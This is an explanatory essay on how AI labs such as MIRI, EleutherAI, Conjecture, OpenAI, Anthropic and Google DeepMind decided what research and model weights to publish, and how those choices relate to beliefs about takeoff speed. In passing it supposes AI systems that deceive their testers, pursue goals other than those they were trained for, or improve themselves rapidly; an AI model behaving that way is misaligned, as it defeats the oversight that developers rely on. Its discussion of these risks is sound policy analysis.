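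Sutskever's argument was about deliberate misuse and how powerful AI would become, not how quickly it would get there. An AGI that took 20 years to go from human ability to far beyond it would still be extremely powerful at the end.

It is also unclear what he thought OpenAI had been wrong about, since withholding GPT-4's design followed the plan in his January 2016 email. He may have meant that OpenAI should have become less open sooner, or that it should never have promised the public so much.

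OpenAI may also have had a legal motive for secrecy. Developers had begun to face lawsuits over copyrighted material in their training data, and a company that does not reveal its data is harder to sue. Vincent asked whether this was one reason OpenAI withheld its data. Sutskever replied that training data was technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

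The secrecy made GPT-4's safety harder to assess. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said that people needed to know what data GPT-4 was trained on to judge where it would fail. Sutskever agreed that more outside study would be good, and OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to its models. That let them test GPT-4's behaviour, but Schmidt's concern was about its training data.

Fear of a sudden jump does not seem to have been the main reason for OpenAI's secrecy, because the company did not become more open in every way as that fear faded. It gave far more people access to its models, but in March 2023, only weeks after arguing for a gradual transition to AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it published much less about how it had built GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2.

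Fear of a sudden AGI is therefore probably an explanation that OpenAI gave later for holding back GPT-2, even if some of its staff had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly. In 2019 the company said it feared misuse, and its work over the following months was consistent with that. In 2023 Sutskever said that competition was the more important reason for withholding GPT-4's design, and competition explains almost all of that decision.

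## Why did some safety researchers stop publishing, and what came of it?

In November 2018, three months before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. MIRI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so its decision can't be explained by the commercial rivalry behind much of OpenAI's later secrecy. Since at least 2013, it had decided case by case whether to publish. Under the new policy, nondisclosure by default, it kept results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no prominent AI research group had done this before.

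### MIRI's reasons

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. In 2017 MIRI started looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps to reduce errors. It wanted a method whose results people could understand and direct. Soares called the larger aim "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

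Soares wanted secrecy partly because MIRI's work might help people build more capable AI. He compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, which makes a computation more reliable but no faster, so publishing it would be harmless. Probability theory was central to developing machine learning that can recognize a cat in a photograph, though the theory alone cannot do so. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might turn out to be of either kind, and that it could take five or ten years to find out which.

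Soares's other reasons concerned productivity. Researchers who worried that an idea might be dangerous tended to shy away from it before they had thought it through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

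Soares discussed timelines but not takeoff speed. He thought short timelines weakened his argument about danger, because if existing methods were about to produce AGI, a new theory would have little time to make AI more capable. He kept the argument because his colleagues disagreed about timelines and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Short timelines strengthened his argument about productivity, since MIRI would need to work faster.

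A belief in fast takeoff may still have influenced him. He wanted researchers to know how to direct the first highly capable systems they built, which matters most if there is no second chance. But someone who expected a slow takeoff could accept everything he wrote about dangerous ideas and distracted researchers.

He expected five substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
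- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas.
- It would get less useful criticism from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

Soares wrote that MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks. By 2018 it had more money and no longer considered outreach its strongest contribution. He therefore attributed the timing to those changes rather than to a new belief about takeoff.

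### What the secret research produced

MIRI still published some work. *Embedded Agency* (2018) examined how to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), written with outside collaborators, examined how training an AI for one goal could produce a system that pursues another. Safety researchers still use the second paper's vocabulary.

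The researcher Scott Garrabrant predicted that MIRI's public work in 2018 would earn a total of 12 points across five research areas, with each area scored on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. He later awarded 8. In its review of the year, MIRI said that it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, and that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. The shortfall could mean that the research went badly or that MIRI made progress it did not publish.

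Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether it failed because MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought remained. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or looked for new ones.

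Soares had expected secrecy to speed up the research considerably. There is no sign that it helped as much as he hoped, though it may have sped up the project without making it fast enough. In both updates MIRI described the work only in general terms, and no full technical account seems to have followed. The institute published other research in 2020, such as new mathematical models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty, but warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

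In January 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

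MIRI had changed its mind about what would help, but it had not come to expect a gradual takeoff. In 2018 it had hoped a small group of researchers could solve the problem in private. The halt it now sought required the support of governments and voters, so MIRI had to explain the danger to them, though it could still withhold technical ideas that might make AI more capable.

### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

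Connor Leahy's views on releasing AI models changed over time. In 2019, as a student in Germany, he tried to recreate the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was withholding. Google let him use its computers for free, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project.

On 6 June Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July, and invited people to talk him out of it. Three OpenAI employees spent an hour with him and told him more about the possible dangers, but did not convince him. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded him to think about the precedent he would set. A week after the announcement, Leahy explained his change of mind in a post titled *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He wrote that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that the field needed "commonly accepted safety norms" before then. If researchers mocked or overtook anyone who delayed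 a release, he argued, they would all end up cutting back on precautions.

He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself. His new argument did not depend on takeoff speed, because a habit of respecting other people's concerns could help whether a dangerous model arrived suddenly or after years of warning.

Leahy also gave up little by withholding the model, since his copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He agreed that withholding it was largely symbolic. One LessWrong reader suspected that he had enjoyed the attention of prestigious people and wanted to feel part of history. But he had argued his original case at length and answered many critics, so his change of mind can be explained without vanity.

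### EleutherAI and the case for release

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Leahy had decided against this kind of release a year earlier. The group released GPT-Neo and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Leahy said GPT-J performed about as well as the second-largest version of GPT-3.

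The group defended these releases in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), which InfoQ (2021) attributed to Leahy. It had three main arguments:

1. Some safety research requires the model's weights, especially research into how a model works internally. GPT-3 had been in use without causing a catastrophe, so models of that size gave researchers a chance to study the technology before it became truly dangerous.
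2. OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that a simple design worked if a developer made it large enough. Several well-funded companies had since built similar models. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of users to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it could not keep the technology from them.
3. Withholding language models would not protect the public from disinformation, since people could already use troll farms and social media. It would also hold up research on defences.

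Leahy also made the second argument in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*. He said such models would become common whatever EleutherAI did, and that EleutherAI's greatest influence would be letting academics study them.

The second argument is strong for large companies and governments but weaker for everyone else. EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could. But the volunteers included skilled engineers, and people who could never have trained GPT-J could download it. The release was low-risk only if those people would do little harm with it.

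EleutherAI also ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the group did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models. Leahy later said that EleutherAI had made at least two discoveries before anyone else and kept them secret for a time. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

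It is unclear whether Leahy supported release because he had come to expect a slow takeoff. In July 2021, soon after GPT-J came out, the podcast host Jim Rutt asked him about takeoff. According to The Jim Rutt Show's rough *Transcript of Currents 038*, Leahy thought it silly to expect an AI to take off overnight, and agreed with Rutt that takeoff would be slower if progress depended on data and computing power rather than on one brilliant algorithm. But he was ambivalent about its exact shape and did not think it mattered much. He expected AGI within 5 to 15 years, and thought people would be in terrible trouble if they had not learned to control it by then.

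Short timelines provided one argument for releasing models. Leahy expected AI to advance so quickly that much more powerful models would exist by the time criminals learned to use existing ones on a large scale. He therefore worried less about misuse of GPT-J than about the shortage of research on controlling its successors.

The argument that had changed his mind in 2019 also applied to GPT-3, since OpenAI was withholding its weights. By 2021 he placed more importance on how many developers could already build such a model and on the researchers who could not. His judgment of who would gain from a release had changed, but there is no evidence that a new view of takeoff caused this.

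### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Leahy then co-founded Conjecture, a for-profit company for alignment research. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered what the company called infohazards, by which it meant information that could bring AGI sooner. Staff had to classify every project in one of three ways:

- **Secret.** Only people named on a written list could know about it.
- **Private.** Particular groups could know, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organization.
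- **Public.** Anyone could know.

Anyone on staff could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy, who oversaw the system, had to justify a refusal. The company could publish private work only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. It was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano as two of these outsiders, and both had commented on the policy. Anyone who leaked on purpose would be fired.

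Conjecture explained its strictness with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.99^30, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

Besides keeping its own inventions secret, Conjecture barred staff from revealing that it was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because this could draw other developers' attention to the technique.

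The policy mostly followed the same principle as EleutherAI's openness, though it looks like a reversal. EleutherAI released models similar to ones other developers already had, and kept some new discoveries to itself. Conjecture expected to make new discoveries, and work on controlling a model can also make the model more useful. Leahy compared the policy to a seat belt and expected to publish most of the company's work eventually. In 2022 he still thought releasing GPT-J had been right, though he said it might have been a mistake.

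Conjecture's publication policy concerned timelines, not takeoff speed. The company believed that AGI was not many years away and that companies were racing towards it. It also planned to sell products. An ordinary business would also want to hide a faster way to train models, but would be unlikely to give outsiders such as Yudkowsky a say in what it published.

### Christiano's case for sharing

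Christiano, who expected a gradual takeoff, argued in 2023 that researchers should reveal more about what AI could do. He had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team (now the separate organization METR) tested models for dangerous abilities. When the team asked him to explain his views on publishing its findings, he wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023). It focuses on language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to break a task into steps and carry them out.

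He thought agents were an unusually safe way to make AI more capable, because people could read and check their steps. He also thought agents would let developers reach a given level of ability with a smaller model, whose hidden reasoning was less likely to be dangerous.

He then argued that neglecting agents would create an overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, someone could later make AI much more capable at little extra cost, and progress would be more sudden. Working on agents early would use up some of those easy improvements.

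Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later. At that rate, the trade is worthwhile only if a later day is worth more than twice as much as a present one. He thought a later day might be worth about twice as much for technical safety research, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study, and more than that for policy. He considered estimates of the later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable, so he was unsure whether speeding up agents would do good or harm.

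He was more confident about the value of sharing information on what models can do. Developers who underestimate a model may protect it badly or test it carelessly, and governments tend to respond to what AI can visibly do. People who build models already know their strengths, so published tests mostly inform everyone else. He guessed that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

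Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good, but he did not agree that agents were safe. He expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make the agents' reasoning harder to check. Christiano thought such training would add little. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to improve both reasoning and agents. Habryka was right that this kind of training would become important, although many models still write out much of their reasoning in words.

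Other readers raised practical objections. One said it mattered whether somebody would soon have built the same agent anyway. Another feared that companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the highest score among all models. A member of the evaluations team replied that the team had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made companies harder to compare.

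One reader noticed that the overhang argument assumed the next big advance would not be fatal. Takeoff speed matters most here, because if AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable in a few weeks, there may be no later period in which to regain the lost time. Christiano's argument about understanding does not have this weakness. He pointed out that in Yudkowsky's own accounts of how AI could cause a disaster, people badly underestimate it, though he expected Yudkowsky to oppose sharing the information anyway.

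MIRI's and Christiano's policies also covered different information, so a laboratory could follow both. MIRI was withholding ideas for new kinds of AI, while Christiano wanted to publish what existing models could do, along with minor details of how to test them.

### Did secrecy slow anyone?

*Publication decisions for large language models* (Cottier, 2022) gives the best available estimates of how much sooner others would have built models similar to GPT-3 if OpenAI had published its training code. It estimates that EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, with a 90% range of one to six months. Meta, which had more experienced staff, would have finished OPT-175B only two weeks sooner, with a range of one to six weeks.

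By contrast, Cottier guessed that just knowing about GPT-3 had sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. The figures are rough and concern different developers, but they support EleutherAI's claim that the announcement mattered more than the missing code, and Conjecture's decision to hide even its interest in a technique. They fit Christiano's position less well, because news of what a model can do may also speed up competitors.

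There is no comparable evidence that MIRI slowed anyone down. It was looking for an alternative to other developers' methods, and did not expect its algorithms to perform tasks such as sorting cat photographs any time soon. Since the main project failed, publishing it would probably not have helped those developers much. MIRI may have withheld some other idea that was dangerous, but outsiders cannot know.

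It is also unclear whether secrecy cost MIRI money. Its spending nearly doubled, from about $3.75 million in 2018 to $7.4 million in 2020, so secrecy did not stop it from raising money. But it came to rely more on one donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided about 27% of its donations in 2018 and about 69% of those it reported in December 2020. Research they could not see may have put off smaller donors, although MIRI also skipped its usual winter fundraiser in 2020.

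Secrecy probably did more harm by limiting outside criticism. Outside researchers might have helped Soares work out whether the theory or MIRI's use of it was at fault. They might also have ignored the work, as he said most had ignored MIRI's earlier work. One reader of Christiano's essay worried that safety researchers who kept quiet about new AI abilities would leave each other unprepared, and said that language model agents had already surprised many of them. The reader still favoured keeping quiet about such abilities for the time being.

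Outsiders could judge Conjecture's approach slightly better, because they could read its rules and might trust the people it consulted. But they could not check whether it followed the rules or classified projects sensibly. The company said that many others had praised the policy but that none had publicly committed to a similar one.

When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark of OpenAI told Axios that the policy was useful partly because it "generates data" about the consequences of such a step. Two years later, outsiders learned that MIRI's main project had failed, but they didn't learn enough about the method to avoid trying it again.

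## How did gradual takeoff become a reason to ship products and withhold the science?

While MIRI kept its ideas private, the largest AI companies of the early 2020s let millions of people use their models but published less about how they built them. OpenAI defended the releases, a policy it calls iterative deployment, by arguing that a gradual transition to AGI is safer than a sudden one and that each release prepares people for the next.

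### The argument in steps

Altman made the case in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which came out in February 2023, three months after the company's chatbot ChatGPT. With the additions OpenAI made in 2025, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI improves continuously, so each system is only somewhat more capable than the last.
2. The next system's problems will therefore resemble the current one's, and lessons from one will carry over to the other.
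3. Developers discover many problems only when people use a system for real tasks. Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without experience.
4. Mistakes cost less while systems are weak.
5. Developers should therefore release systems often, so that people, businesses and governments can adjust in small steps. A developer that kept several generations private and then released the latest would cause the shock it hoped to avoid.

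An AI can improve smoothly and still fail in a new way, for example when it first becomes able to deceive the people testing it. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. After reading a draft of Altman's essay, Soares told him that he expected sharp changes and did not think releasing weak systems would smooth them out. He also suspected Altman of rationalizing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable.

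Progress can also be continuous without being safe. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* considers one meaning of "continuous", that new results fit the trend people would have drawn from past data. But OpenAI also expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. MIRI replied that being able to predict such an upheaval would not make it safer.

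The pace matters because learning from releases takes time. Suppose a developer needs six months to release a system, find its main problems and fix them in the next one. Davidson's forecast of three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do all of them would allow six rounds of this, and the further year to significantly superhuman AI would allow two. A three-month takeoff would not allow one. Altman expected the final stages to go "pretty quickly" even if the transition started slowly. If he was right, developers using iterative deployment would learn least about the final systems, which would be the most dangerous.

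Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. He did not say what evidence would show such a shift. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander compared the company to an oil firm that keeps drilling while promising to act well once climate change becomes a crisis. He worried that such a firm would wait for a final proof that never came.

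### Sooner but slower

In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that takeoff could be slow or fast and that AGI could come soon or late. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier. They also seemed to make a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less unused computing power, known as a compute overhang.

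LessWrong commenters on *Planning for AGI and beyond* disagreed about whether this made sense. One pointed out that developers in 2023 could still spend far more on computing, so if AGI arrived before they did, there would still be plenty of room for a sudden jump. Another thought Altman was making a different comparison, with a world where everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years. Hardware would improve so much in that time that AGI might then run on a small cluster of computers or even a laptop.

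The footnote is more plausible on the second reading, but it is then a reason only to avoid a long pause followed by a sudden restart, and it doesn't show that a company working steadily on AGI should work faster.

OpenAI did not apply the preference consistently either. Less than a month after the essay, it said it had delayed GPT-4 partly because of the risk of shortening timelines. That reason contradicts its view that short timelines are safer, unless it thought timelines were already short enough, which it did not say.

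### Access without the weights

OpenAI had started selling access to its models well before Altman wrote the essay. In June 2020 it opened an application programming interface (API) to GPT-3. Customers sent text to the model running on OpenAI's computers and got text back, but they never received the weights.

In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing the model:

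- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that mostly big companies could have used the weights.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas it could not change anyone's access to an open-source model that turned out to be harmful.

None of these reasons concerns takeoff. The third, misuse, was also the reason OpenAI had given for withholding GPT-2, and the API addressed it better than staged release had. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live and asked how the customer would prevent abuse. It said it would cut off anyone who used the model for spam, harassment or deception.

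The 2020 announcement also contains an early version of the argument for iterative deployment. OpenAI wrote that powerful AI would be hard to release safely, and that working with customers would help it learn how to release future systems. It presented this learning as a benefit of selling a product that it also needed for revenue. In September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

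At this stage OpenAI was withholding the weights but still publishing the science. Its GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and described its training. The company stopped publishing such details with GPT-4.

Iterative deployment gives developers a good reason to prefer an API to open weights, because they learn much less from a downloaded copy and cannot correct its faults.

The argument for shipping products gives no comparable reason to withhold methods. Customers can discover a model's faults whether or not the company publishes how it trained the model. A belief in gradual takeoff also weakens the safety case for secrecy, because a rival that copies the method gets only a somewhat better model. A company that holds this belief and still keeps its methods secret needs another reason, such as concern about misuse, competition or encouraging a race.

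In another footnote in 2023, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been wrong to think it should release everything, and that it now wanted to work out how to share access to its systems and their benefits safely. He gave no reason for this change based on takeoff speed. He still saw huge benefits in society understanding what was happening, and he called for independent audits before new systems were released and for governments to have insight into very large training runs.

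These proposals follow from the argument better than secrecy does. People can adapt only to AI they know about. If a developer uses a much better model internally than the one it sells, the public's experience lags behind the technology, and a later release may cause the kind of shock that iterative deployment is meant to prevent. A gradualist company therefore has reason to reveal what its unreleased models can do, even if it keeps their design private.

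### Would more chips make takeoff faster?

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that this contradicted what he had written about overhang a year earlier. If AI needs huge amounts of computing power to go from human level to far beyond it, a shortage of chips will slow takeoff, and making chips plentiful will remove that limit. Altman was unlikely to raise the whole sum, but even 1% of it would have nearly doubled the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment.

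Some commenters on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* at LessWrong defended Altman's chip plan. They argued that an overhang consists of *unused* hardware. If developers use new chips as soon as they are made, AI will improve as the supply grows, and people will see problems as they appear. One commenter, who worked on AI chips, compared this with a world in which nobody invests in AI for 20 years while the price of computing halves every two to three years. By then, hardware that once cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion, and whoever worked out how to build AI could make it far more powerful almost immediately.

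The same reader thought that chips specialized for today's networks would make a sudden jump less likely, because they might not run a very different and more dangerous kind of AI. Another reader suggested that if many people already used fairly capable AI, the first AGI would have fewer easy ways to gain power.

A critic answered with two thought experiments. If a century of technical progress happened tonight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If everyone instead slept for 20 years and then carried on, AGI would arrive later but takeoff would be just as fast. So bringing AGI forward does not always slow takeoff, and the effect depends on which obstacle people remove. If a shortage of chips is the main obstacle between present systems and dangerous ones, someone who wants a slow takeoff should not relieve it. The critic also expected factories for specialized chips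 to increase the supply of flexible ones. One of the plan's defenders then admitted that they had perhaps been "carried away" with the idea of overhangs.

A company can move busy chips to another task, though the defence is right that they differ from idle ones. Hassabis said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (January 2026) that companies now had to balance serving customers against training models. Suppose a company uses 10% of its chips for research and 90% for customers. By cutting off its customers, it could increase its research computing tenfold without buying more chips. It would normally lose too much money, but it might accept the loss if its AI had begun to improve itself quickly, and the hardware it bought for its products could then become an overhang at the worst time.

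This possibility has become more relevant since 2023. The Obsolete essayist later wrote that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Sarah Friar of OpenAI described a commercial cycle in which better chips and models lead to better products, more demand and further improvement. By then, OpenAI had designed its own chip for running models. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They hoped to have AI systems doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. A large supply of chips would let OpenAI run many more of these systems.

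Altman and Pachocki also wanted an international organization that could slow development when necessary. Such an organization could keep a large stock of chips from causing a fast takeoff, if governments created it in time and gave it the power to limit how companies used their hardware.

Altman's worry about an overhang does not seem to have guided OpenAI's hardware purchases, though it did affect how the company described its policy. Sutskever wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage" in 2017, long before Altman argued that AGI should come early to avoid an overhang, and the company kept seeking more hardware afterwards.

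### Anthropic's two kinds of restraint

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic explained this decision in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which appeared six days before GPT-4.

Anthropic divided its research into three areas. Capabilities research makes AI better at tasks in general, for example through more efficient language models. Anthropic generally didn't publish this research because it didn't want to speed up progress. The second area, which it called alignment capabilities, develops ways to train AI to be more helpful, honest and harmless. The third, alignment science, tests whether those methods work and studies what happens inside a model. Anthropic had published work in both safety areas.

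Like OpenAI, Anthropic expected AI to improve fairly predictably as developers used more computing power. It estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs would grow about 1,000-fold over the next five years, compared with about 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Many of its staff felt that a 1,000-fold increase could produce human-level performance on most tasks.

Anthropic was much less certain about what would follow. It did not estimate the speed of takeoff, but it thought that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". It would have preferred a transition lasting centuries. The company also did not know whether safety would be easy or impossible, and warned that evidence for the worst case might appear suddenly. It wrote that some dangers might emerge only once AI could deceive people, so solving existing problems would not guarantee solving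 later ones.

Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that developers learn about safety by trying things out, but it expected most of the evidence to come from its own experiments. A company can run those without releasing anything, so Anthropic could believe in learning step by step and still keep Claude private. OpenAI's belief that lessons come from each system justifies selling the system to millions of people only if public use reveals things that laboratory tests cannot.

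Anthropic wrote that it built large models itself because researchers cannot do some of the most important safety work through an API, including studying how a model works internally and retraining it. For the same reason, customers and outside researchers who can only send text to Claude cannot check much of that work. EleutherAI had cited these limits of API access to argue for releasing weights.

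By March 2023 Anthropic had begun offering Claude to customers. It said the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. That fits its original reason for holding Claude back, since releasing a model similar to those already on sale reveals little about what is possible. But it also meant that Anthropic's restraint would last only until competitors caught up.

Anthropic then had to decide whether to release models that were better than everyone else's. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader reported that an employee had recently described a plan to stay near the front in capabilities without leading, to avoid speeding up the race. Other people who had spoken to Anthropic's leaders came away with the same impression, and some understood that it would release only its second-best models. *Core views on AI safety* says that the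 company tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities, but it doesn't promise to avoid leading or to withhold the best models.

Anthropic's restraint did not last. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and reported that the model beat its rivals on most common tests. In May 2025 it called Claude Opus 4 the best coding model in the world. Critics complained that the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Anthropic could answer that it had always said safety research required models near the frontier, and that such models cost a great deal to build. That cost explains why it needed revenue, but it could have studied its best model without selling it.

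There is no sign that Anthropic had come to expect a slower takeoff before these releases. It continued to withhold capabilities research, which also protected its methods from competitors. But it stopped holding back models, a practice that had lost it customers, until it began restricting some of its strongest ones in 2026.

### Google DeepMind and the end of open publishing

In 2016, Hassabis had warned OpenAI's founders about open-sourcing AI, but DeepMind kept publishing influential research for years. Its 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, for example, showed that many of the best language models had been trained inefficiently and that developers could get more capability from the same computing power.

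Hassabis told TIME in January 2023 that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing this research would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use it to release more powerful models without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". EleutherAI had defended its releases similarly. Hassabis also said that the industry might soon have to stop publishing openly. He was concerned about freeloaders, including governments, who read other people's research but contributed none of their own.

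Freeloading would be a problem at any takeoff speed. The complaint is partly about fairness and competition, but careless freeloaders could also be a safety concern. Hassabis was also more cautious than OpenAI about products, and advised against moving fast and breaking things. At that time, DeepMind published much of its science but was still considering whether to offer its chatbot, Sparrow, to a limited group of users. OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 while withholding its science.

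ChatGPT's success put pressure on Google, which merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in April 2023. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) lists stricter vetting and more bureaucracy among the changes. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts the report, which describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

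The reported motive was commercial. Investors feared that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI, and DeepMind had become central to Google's efforts to make money from AI. The six-month embargo supports this explanation, because it is long enough for Google to put a discovery into a product before competitors can copy it. It does little to protect against careless developers, who would still get the paper, possibly closer to the time when AI becomes dangerous. Someone who feared that a published idea could start a fast takeoff would want to withhold it for much longer.

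Researchers at the data company Zeki suggested that DeepMind's tighter rules might have made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish. Zeki found that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). The rules are a plausible reason for some of the departures, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic was the most popular destination and generally did not publish capabilities research either.

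In April 2025, the same month as the *Financial Times* report, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. One of its assumptions was "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If this held, the company could test its safety methods as AI improved and correct them before the stakes became too high.

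This assumption relates capability to inputs rather than to time, so it does not imply a slow takeoff. For example, if AI systems take over AI research and do ten years' worth of it in one year, capabilities could rise smoothly with research effort and still advance by a decade in that year. The paper treated such acceleration as a serious possibility. DeepMind's engineers might then have enough intermediate systems to learn from, but governments and the public would have very little time to react.

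Approximate continuity also gives no reason to delay papers about generative AI. If anything, it makes a single paper less dangerous, since one more idea should not cause a sudden jump.

### Similar beliefs, different disclosure

By 2025 all three companies expected AI to improve fairly continuously and thought the last stages might go quickly, but they differed a good deal in what they disclosed.

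| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected course of AI | A series of increasingly useful systems, perhaps with a quick final stage | Predictable improvement, perhaps followed by an especially swift transition | No large jumps relative to inputs, but possible acceleration |
| Capabilities research | Detailed paper for GPT-3, few details for GPT-4 | Generally unpublished | Published widely at first, with a six-month embargo on some papers reported in 2025 |
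| Weights | Withheld for its main models, but released for the gpt-oss models in 2025 | Withheld for every version of Claude | Withheld for Gemini, but released for the smaller Gemma models |
| Safety research | Published | Published | Published |

The row on weights is the hardest to explain by beliefs about takeoff. A company that expects continuous progress could release the weights of weaker models because they are unlikely to be dangerous, or withhold them because it could not correct the models' faults after release. OpenAI and Google released weights for weaker models, while Anthropic withheld its own. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic cited misuse, worrying that attackers might use a capable model to turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years to build.

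The companies agreed most about publishing safety research, as Bostrom had recommended, but they had to decide what counted as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began largely as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Anthropic acknowledged that people disputed whether it was safety work, and maintained that it was. Publishing such a method may make other developers' models both safer and easier to sell.

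## Do developers who release weights reject a fast takeoff?

Some do, but not all. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was the best-known person to argue both that developers should release weights and that AI would not take off suddenly. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, now expects AI to improve itself and still releases some weights. OpenAI also released the weights of two models after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a fast takeoff had become more plausible.

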